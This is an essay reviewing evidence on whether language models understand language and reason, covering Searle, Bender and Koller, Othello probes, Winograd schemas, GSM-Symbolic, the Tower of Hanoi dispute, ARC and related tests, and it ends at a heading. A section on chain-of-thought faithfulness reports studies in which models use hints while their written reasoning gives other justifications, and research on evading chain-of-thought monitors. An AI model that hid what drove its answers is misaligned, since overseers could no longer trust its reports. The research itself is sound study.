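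Analysing a sentence is harder than judging whether it is grammatical. Linguists call the skill of analysis metalinguistic ability, and many fluent speakers have little of it. *Large Linguistic Models*, which Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes first posted in 2023 and later extended, asked models to diagram sentences written for the test. Some had two possible readings, such as "Rowan fed his pet chicken", and others had one clause nested inside another. The paper also asked models to work out the sound rules of small invented languages, so that they couldn't have memorised the answers. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did far better than the earlier models. It could find the nested clauses, diagram them and add another level of nesting.

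Critics have kept looking for harder questions. In one from a 2025 study, a model must pretend that "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, then say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, discuss this question and admit they weren't sure how to answer it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics wanted and added that the answer would depend on whether the verb takes its subject and object as English "please" does. This was a single attempt at one prompt, and Futrell and Mahowald don't recommend testing models this way. They also warn that a model may use one mechanism to answer questions about grammar and another to write ordinary sentences. So o1's tree diagrams are good evidence that it can do some linguistics, but much weaker evidence about how it produces a sentence.

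### The Chinese room and the octopus

Some philosophers say a system could get all of this right and still mean nothing by it. The best-known argument for this comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories, for example whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger had eaten it. He imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and a computer running the same program does nothing more than he does.

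In later work he put the argument as a set of premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they handle symbols by their shape alone.
2. Minds have content: our thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by shape is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. Many critics answered that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Others suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle said this would only bring more symbols into the room.

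Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the third premise in 1990 with an analogy. Someone who doubts that light consists of electromagnetic waves might wave a magnet around in a dark room, see no light, and think he has refuted the theory. He is making electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. Likewise, watching a man leaf through a rulebook may not help us judge what the same kind of process amounts to at great speed and scale. Our failure to imagine understanding in the room is therefore weak evidence that there is none, though the analogy doesn't show that the system understands.

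Searle's Chinese room argument applies unchanged to language models, since a model's calculations are as formal as the rulebook in the room. He granted perfect answers from the start, so no test result could count against his argument, and he can't use a model's mistakes as evidence for it.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a claim about training in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), and this one has more contact with experiments. They define meaning as a relation between the forms of language (marks, sounds, strings of text) and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument then runs as follows:

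1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it.
4. So a language model trained on form alone can't learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" (2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. It illustrates this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut in and impersonate one of the people. It can manage small talk, but then the other person writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

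Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2 and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice, but they have learned from enormous amounts of text about bears, sticks and weapons, whereas the octopus had only the islanders' chatter to learn from. The bear message is therefore a poor test of the third premise. That premise is still open to question, because one side of a relation can carry a lot of information about the other. The second premise no longer describes most chatbots accurately. Developers also train them on images, human ratings and problems with checkable answers, and Bender and Koller had allowed that data of this kind could provide some meaning.

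A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Most of the paper is about the energy large models use and the prejudices in their training data. Its title gave the usual name to the sceptical view that a model stitches together bits of language it has seen, based on how likely they are to go together and without reference to meaning. This view includes a factual claim about what happens inside a model, and researchers can investigate that claim.

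### What a network learned from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues examined such a claim in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a small GPT-type network on about 20 million games, with moves chosen at random from the legal ones. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, with no description of the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries. It did almost as well on a kind of opening that the researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

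Next they looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the first network's internal activity, to classify each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also altered the activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. This shows that the network was using something like a board to predict moves.

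So a system that sees only strings can build a model of the thing that produced them. Futrell and Mahowald think the same applies to grammar, and that a system trained on strings may represent more than strings, just as people who learned language by ear can represent more than sounds. Keller and Eisenmann likewise reject the argument that a model with a simple training objective can learn only memorised patterns. Training rewards a model for meeting the objective, and representing the board internally is one way to meet it.

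Othello is an unusually favourable case, however, because it has a few exact rules and the board fully determines which moves are legal. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues further trained sequence models to reconstruct the Othello board. The models often got discs wrong, but in ways that left the same moves legal. They seemed to have learned enough about the board to pick the next move, but not always much more. A defender of Bender and Koller can also argue that even a perfect internal board isn't *about* any wooden board, because the network has never had contact with one.

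How much that matters depends on what one thinks meaning is. Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning comes largely from its connections to other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view for language models in 2022, and if it is right, Bender and Koller's first premise is too narrow. Others think meaning comes in degrees. Holger Lyre argued in 2024 that words can be grounded in a system's internal organisation, in a community of speakers and in causal contact with the world, and that models have at least a little of all three. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026), Popescu-Belis suggests that models may understand language in their own way, though he describes their knowledge as disembodied and says the answer depends on the criteria. The Othello result and the lack of a body are both relevant on a graded view, but neither matters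 on Searle's.

### Common sense and Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque wanted a test of common sense that a machine couldn't pass with verbal tricks. In 2011 he proposed what he called Winograd schemas, after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Here is one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too *big*. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too *small*. What is too small?

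In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar allows either reading in both versions. Word associations shouldn't settle the question either, because trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. Anyone who knows how objects fit into containers gets both versions right without noticing the ambiguity. Levesque required a good schema to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a collection of text would reliably give the answer. He thought a machine that passed would be doing something we would call thinking in a person.

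At first, programs did poorly on the schemas. In a 2016 competition the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. Two years later, Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used a language model to calculate which full sentence was more probable ("because the trophy is too big" or "because the suitcase is too big"). They reached 63.7% on a standard set of 273 questions, and GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019. Later that year a team led by Keisuke Sakaguchi trained the model RoBERTa on tens of thousands of similar questions and got 90.1%, compared with around 92% for people.

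*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues posted in 2022, accepted that machines had passed. Davis and his co-author Leora Morgenstern had helped Levesque develop the challenge, and another co-author, Gary Marcus, was a frequent critic of language models. The group did not conclude that machines now had common sense, because they thought answering the pronoun questions used to test for it had turned out to be easier than having it.

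Critics of Levesque's test had some evidence for their doubts. An earlier check had found that word associations pointed to the answer in about 13% of the standard questions, so those questions had never met Levesque's condition. Elazar and colleagues (2021) gave credit only when a model got both halves of a pair right, and several popular models without special training fell to chance. OpenAI also reported that 45% of the questions overlapped with GPT-3's training data, although removing them lowered its score by less than three points.

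These flaws explain part of the scores from 2019 and 2020, but the original reasoning was still wrong. Levesque's condition excluded *obvious* statistical tests, which in 2011 meant something like counting how often words occur together. The mistake was to infer that nothing trained on the statistics of text could pass, since predicting text well enough can require information about which things fit inside which. In 2023, Davis surveyed more than a hundred tests of common sense and found that many contained faulty items and that large areas of everyday knowledge had no test at all, which is a good reason to distrust both high and low scores.

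Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more specific example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. Everyone knows this, but LeCun said he believed no text explains it, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. ChatGPT came out that November, and models of its generation could answer what happens to the object.

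The podcast may have put the example into later training data, so the exact wording is no longer a good test. But LeCun's argument fails more generally, because he assumed that a model can learn a physical fact from text only if some text states it. People rarely write that objects move with tables, but they do write about coffee that spills when somebody bumps the desk and plates that slide when a ship rolls. A model can learn the regularity from these consequences, much as the Othello network learned the board. LeCun may still be right that some physical knowledge leaves too little evidence in writing for this to work, but the table example isn't such a case.

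More recent evidence on common sense is mixed and often poor. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of a 2025 workshop that even the best models remain fragile on many cognitive tasks, and that small changes which wouldn't bother a person can throw them off. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested something close to Dreyfus's worry about relevance. It gave models ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, a building about to collapse and mimosa in bloom, and asked which ones matter for a walk to the library. Several commercial models scored well, but Oka devised the scoring criteria herself, ran each model only five times and compared none of them with people. The prompt also gave the models a short list of facts to sort, whereas Dreyfus's problem was that nobody can list all the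 facts that might matter.

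## Step-by-step reasoning

Critics who say that language models can't reason usually mean that models can't reach an answer by steps that hold whatever the content. For example, if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C, whether the letters stand for whales or for invented creatures. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as a person's or machine's use of logical steps to achieve a "novel" goal. The goal must be novel because there are two easier ways to solve a familiar problem. The solver can remember the answer from before (recall), or recognise the type of problem and write down the steps that usually follow, without checking that they apply (pattern completion).

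All three methods give the same answer to a familiar problem. To tell the methods apart, researchers alter a rule, swap the numbers, add a distraction or make the problem longer. A drop in accuracy then suggests that the model had been relying on recall or pattern completion.

People don't reliably meet the strict definition either. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule you have to turn over A and 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 could break it. Most people miss the 7, but most choose the right cards when a rule of the same form is about who may drink beer. In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025), Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues gave six older models 240 puzzles of this sort and 1,000 questions from the American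 bar exam. They concluded that skill at law carries over only weakly to general reasoning, though six models are very few for a correlation.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 kinds of task, including arithmetic, programming, logic and chess, and changed a usual assumption in each. Their clearest example is addition in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 46, you start with 5 + 6, which is eleven, or one nine and two left over. You write 2 and carry 1, then 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 82. In base 10 it would be 81. The procedure is the same, but someone who has only memorised ordinary sums will get the wrong answer.

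GPT-4, told to think step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It knew what base 9 was, since it could name the number after a given one 90% of the time. It scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9. Its accuracy at working out what short programs would print fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when lists were numbered from one instead of zero. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

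Worked examples closed much of the gap in arithmetic. One example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9, sixteen examples raised it from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the gap never closed completely and that further examples helped less and less. But the examples didn't change the model's parameters, and sixteen of them can't cover the thousands of possible two-digit sums. The model must already have had most of a general method for adding, which the instruction alone had not brought out.

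Wu and colleagues did not test people. They suspected that people would also do worse on the altered tasks when short of time, but would manage with enough time to reason and revise. They also acknowledged that base 9 might simply be harder, since its sums have more digits on average. Their conclusion was more moderate than critics often suggest when citing the results. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks generally did better on the altered ones too, which they took as a sign that one system can both reason and recite.

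### School problems and the small kiwis

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 parallel tests of 100 questions, then ran 25 models on them. Changing the names made little difference to average scores, but changing the numbers lowered them. Models also did worse as questions gained extra conditions. Most models scored higher on the original questions than on the new versions, which suggests they had seen the originals in training, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

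They also emphasized how widely a model's score varied across the 50 tests. The best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. They wrote that one wouldn't expect such variation from a pupil who really understood mathematics. Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that chance alone produces variation of this kind. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and over 50 tests the best and worst scores should be roughly 18 points apart. The scores of a pupil who got one question in five wrong would vary as much. The objection doesn't affect the models' lower averages, which are stronger evidence than the variation.

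The best-known result came from adding a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Accuracy dropped for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail mostly didn't help.

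This looks like pattern completion. In most school problems every number is used, and the phrase "but five of them" usually signals a subtraction. The models' written steps include the subtraction, with no explanation of why size should matter.

But children make a similar mistake. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the younger pupils added the numbers or combined them in some other way. They had learned that a teacher's question has an answer and that its numbers are there to be used. The kiwi result shows a real weakness in the models of 2024, but we can't say that it separates models from people, because Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models with an imagined pupil instead of real ones.

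### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 another Apple team, with several of the same members, published the most disputed study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team used four puzzles instead of mathematics questions so that they could raise the difficulty in small steps. They compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions without extended reasoning, usually running each 25 times on each size of puzzle. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero for both.

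In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, you first move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to the target peg, then the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N discs take 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one.

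Lawsen (2025) pointed out in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the answers soon become too long for the models to write. Each move takes about 10 tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning. Lawsen credits the reply mostly to the model Claude Opus.

| Discs | Moves needed | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of the limit |
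|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 13 or more discs, a model was certain to fail however well it reasoned, and Shojaee's team has since removed every case above 12. But the accuracy of most of the models had already collapsed before nine discs, where the list takes up a small part of the limit. Lawsen concedes this and argues that models choose to stop early. He quotes one that wrote out part of a solution and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

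That explanation accounts for answers that break off, but not for illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within about the first 100 moves with ten. They had also put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, but performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

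Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the limit on output length explains the failures. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, but it still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth endlessly without breaking a rule. The output limit therefore can't be the main cause of failure at eight discs, at least for this model.

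The remaining failure is in carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, which doesn't necessarily mean that the system lacks the method. A system that knew the method perfectly but got one token in a thousand wrong would write an error-free list for five discs about 73% of the time, for eight discs about 8% of the time, and for ten discs almost never. On a graph, this would look like a collapse. Shojaee's team did rule out one source of mistakes, since turning off the random element in how DeepSeek-R1 picks its tokens made no improvement, but a system can still make mistakes without that randomness.

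Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple team answered that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compared it to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. They're right that the models could be recalling the program. But the solution method in their own version of the task is equally familiar, so that version mostly tests whether a model can apply the method hundreds of times without a mistake. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model, but it is only one part of reasoning.

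Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, publicised the study in the *Guardian* under a headline about puzzles that a child can do. Others replied that few people could write out a thousand moves without an error either. Marcus granted this but answered that we're entitled to expect machines to do what we can't. This is a reasonable standard for engineering, since ordinary programs solve the puzzle perfectly. But a test that people would also fail can't show that they have a capacity models lack.

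### Crossing the river

In the second disputed puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee's team used a three-person boat once there were more than three pairs. Lawsen noticed that the puzzle has no solution with that boat and six or more pairs, which meant the team had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. The team withdrew those cases but defended the finding, because the models were already failing with three pairs and a two-person boat, which takes only 11 moves.

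Dellibarda Varela's team used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rules are never broken, and the 197 crossings just repeat the same two steps. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few routes work and none follows an obvious pattern. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the version that had defeated the earlier models.

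The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs. The Apple researchers partly agree, since they warn against comparing difficulty between puzzles and suggest that models may have seen few large river crossings in training. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues add that size can also be a misleading measure of difficulty within a single puzzle. All these experiments used models from the first half of 2025, so they provide little evidence about whether current approaches are meeting "fundamental barriers", as the Apple researchers thought they might be.

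### From school problems to research mathematics

Mathematics tests have a longer record, and solving their problems takes more than patience. In 2022, Google's PaLM model got about 18% of GSM8K questions right when asked to answer directly, and about 57% after researchers showed it a few examples with the steps written out. Within two years the best models were solving nearly all GSM8K problems, so researchers could no longer use the test to distinguish between them.

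High scores on old competition papers are hard to interpret because the papers and their solutions are online. Shojaee's team noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 AIME, although people had done better in 2025. They suggest that the older problems had leaked into training data.

The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids much of this trouble by setting new problems every year and asking for full proofs. Keller and Eisenmann describe how AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning to write formal proofs, reached silver-medal level in 2024. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level. Both solved the same five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

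The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a still harder benchmark, from mathematicians' unpublished problems, with answers that a program can check. When it launched Tier 4, the most difficult level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark. QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set that month. GPT-6 Astra then solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

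The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model as good as Astra would have scored over 50% on the full set. Contamination is a fair worry, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the original problems. But Epoch had kept some back, and a score of 97.6% on so few problems means the model failed only about one.

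Proving problems that haven't been set before is strong evidence of reasoning, as Mirzadeh and colleagues defined it. A model can't recall the proof of a new problem, and a proof fails if a single essential step is wrong. Pattern completion may still help a model decide what to try, as it helps human mathematicians. Success on these proofs doesn't show that a model will also ignore irrelevant details in easy problems, so reliability on easy problems needs its own tests.

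### Whether the written steps are the real ones

The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes may not match the process that led to its answer, so reading it may not settle the dispute. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches that process.

One way to test faithfulness is to alter the chain of reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short or inserted mistakes, then had the model continue to an answer. On some sets of questions the answer often changed, so the model had been using the steps. On others it rarely changed, which suggests that the model would have given the same answer regardless of the steps.

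Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, looked for influences on a model's answer that its chain of thought leaves out. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In the other cases, the chain usually gave some other justification for an answer the hint had caused.

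However, a model can easily use a hint like this without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, repeated such experiments with tasks too hard to do without written steps, and the models then revealed what they were doing. They distinguish chains of thought that rationalise an answer from those that compute it. This distinction fits the theoretical limits on what a Transformer can solve if it has to answer at once.

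Writing out steps can make a model less accurate. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step, it got 60.2% of base-8 sums right, compared with 82.3% when they didn't. They suggest that a model may sometimes have memorised the answers to a task without being able to derive them. Models also do some reasoning without writing it down. Keller and Eisenmann describe research that traced multi-step symbolic reasoning in circuits inside a network.

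Neither an unfaithful chain nor a sensible-looking one therefore proves whether the model reasoned. This matters less for a mathematical proof, because a reader can check whether each step follows from the ones before it, however the model found them. It matters a great deal when someone reads the chain to learn why a model recommended, for example, a medical treatment, because a plausible justification could hide what actually influenced the recommendation.

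Some critics now focus on how models produce answers rather than on the answers themselves. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported Melanie Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that doesn't think or reason as people do, and that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She may well be right, and no benchmark score could show otherwise. But her claim differs from the older one that models only imitate reasoning.

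### Reasoning only where answers can be checked

Another response to models' record in mathematics is that they reason only where a computer can check the answer. Some such limit is likely because the checkable problems used to train reasoning models are common in arithmetic and programming but rare in history or law. Keller and Eisenmann accordingly describe the progress on benchmarks as a jump in the ability to solve "automatically verifiable, text-based problems".

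It's plausible that models improve fastest on problems of this kind. The stronger claim, that they can't reason about anything else, has less support. The olympiad proofs of 2025 are a partial counterexample, since they were in ordinary language and human graders had to read them. But experts nearly always agree on whether a mathematical argument works, so the proofs don't settle whether models can reason in fields where experts disagree.

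The critics' earlier evidence can't support this claim either. They chose sums in base 9, the kiwi problem and the Tower of Hanoi partly because a short program can check the answers. If models reason only about checkable problems, they do reason about problems like these, which the critics had denied. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method of checking every step may not work in less structured subjects.

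A fair test would need questions where the quality of an argument matters more than its conclusion, such as how to read an ambiguous contract or why a company failed. Experts would have to grade arguments by people and by models without knowing which were which. They would also have to agree with one another often enough for the grades to be reliable, and they might not agree on many of these questions.

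## Solving new kinds of problem and learning from little

The tests with base 9 and small kiwis used altered versions of tasks the models could already do. Some critics make a broader claim, which is older than language models. They think people can combine familiar parts in new ways, work out an unfamiliar task from a few examples, and keep what they learn, while neural networks need enormous amounts of data and still fail when something is new.

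### Jumping twice

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on neural networks as a theory of the mind. It relied on what they called systematicity, the fact that being able to think one thought brings with it the ability to think certain others. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
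2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Reusable parts combined by rules would explain it, because the same parts and the same rule produce both thoughts.
4. A neural network needn't have such parts. Someone could wire a network that represents the first thought but not the second.
5. So neural networks don't explain human thought, unless they are just a way of building a system of parts and rules.

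The fourth premise is that a network might not be systematic, which is weaker than the claim that it can't be. Rule-based programs might not be systematic either, since a programmer could write one that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". The "unless" in the conclusion also meant that a systematic network wouldn't refute the argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the network was a system of parts and rules running on unusual hardware.

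Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the idea into a test called SCAN in 2018. A network takes a command in simplified English and has to output the matching actions. For "walk left twice", the right answer is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer, on a random 80% of about 20,000 commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. In another experiment, the training data included "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination but "jump" only by itself. The best network then got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right. When the new commands differed only in being longer than the training commands, it got about a fifth right.

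A person who learns a new verb can use it with "twice" straight away. Lake and Baroni tested this ability in 2023 by teaching 25 people invented words that stood for coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one, and "dax fep" three red ones, then "wif fep" should mean three green ones. People got about 81% of these questions right. The researchers also trained a small Transformer on many such puzzles, changing the words' meanings each time so that only the way of combining them carried over. It got about 82% right and, as its training had encouraged, made some of the same mistakes as the people. The same method solved the "jump" problem in SCAN almost perfectly but failed completely on longer action sequences.

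Large language models overcame the length problem with some help. Denny Zhou and colleagues showed in 2022 that an OpenAI model trained on code could solve at least 99% of SCAN, including the longer commands, after seeing 14 worked examples. The examples showed it how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those first. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 16%. The researchers supplied this method, but the model had to apply it to thousands of new commands.

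So a network can be systematic, and the failures of 2018 were due to the particular networks tested and how they were trained. Fodor and Pylyshyn's second premise is harder to settle, because they required systematicity to follow from the design of the mind, and Lake and Baroni's network needed practice. But children practise too, and nobody has shown that the mind's design makes people systematic without practice.

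### Letters in the wrong order

Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell have used letter-string puzzles since the 1980s to study analogy, which they regard as the way people apply what they know to a new situation. In one such puzzle, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, without being given any examples to learn from, matched or beat American undergraduates on most of the kinds of analogy they tested, including letter strings.

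Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 had learned how the ordinary alphabet appears in text. They made up alphabets with some letters swapped, or with symbols in place of the letters, and printed the new order above each question. With *b* and *u* swapped, *s t b* is a run of neighbours, and moving its last letter one step forward gives *s t v*. People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. The models could usually name the next letter in a changed alphabet, so they had understood the instructions.

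Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that many of the puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which these models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run programs, it solved the changed puzzles about as well as people did. This answers part of the objection well, because GPT-4 itself had to work out that the last letter moved two places before a program could count the positions. The result also means that GPT-4 alone couldn't reliably carry out an analogy it had found, much as models given the Tower of Hanoi method still made illegal moves.

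In a March 2026 interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell said analogy is part of how people make sense of new things, and that she still didn't think language models had that kind of capacity. But she also thought that individual people are less general than we assume, and that much of our generality comes from living among others.

### Intelligence as efficiency

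François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. With enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, an engineer can make a system as skilled as she likes at a particular task, as IBM did with chess. The skill then tells us about the engineer's effort. Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula is:

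intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system has before it starts the task, and experience is what it gets while learning it. The difficulty of generalising is high when the situations the system will face differ a lot from those it has seen. Suppose two systems become equally good at a game, but one needed ten practice rounds and the other ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this formula, though a test of skill would give them the same score. Chollet defined each quantity using the lengths of computer programs, and nobody can calculate those lengths exactly, so the formula can guide the design of a test but can't be used to score one. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new roads to places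 nobody has been.

With the definition, he published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that every black area enclosed by green has turned yellow. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* explains that the tasks rely only on "core knowledge", such as the ideas of objects and counting that infants have or soon acquire, to keep extra schooling or training from giving any person or machine an advantage.

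A program called icecuber won the first competition in 2020 with about 20%, mainly by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations on the grids. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later GPT-4o had reached only 5%. In December 2024, an early version of o3, OpenAI's second reasoning model, got 75.7% within the competition's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks but not AGI, because it still failed some tasks that people find very easy.

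ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Chollet and his colleagues had published their reasons for it two weeks before OpenAI announced o3's result, so it was not a response to o3. The 2020 competition entries had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, many by brute search, so about half the test measured something other than intelligence. The new tasks kept the grids but combined several rules, or made a rule depend on something else in the picture. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and that the best of them reached 24%. Those teams worked under strict limits on computing. Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in February 2026.

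### Games without instructions

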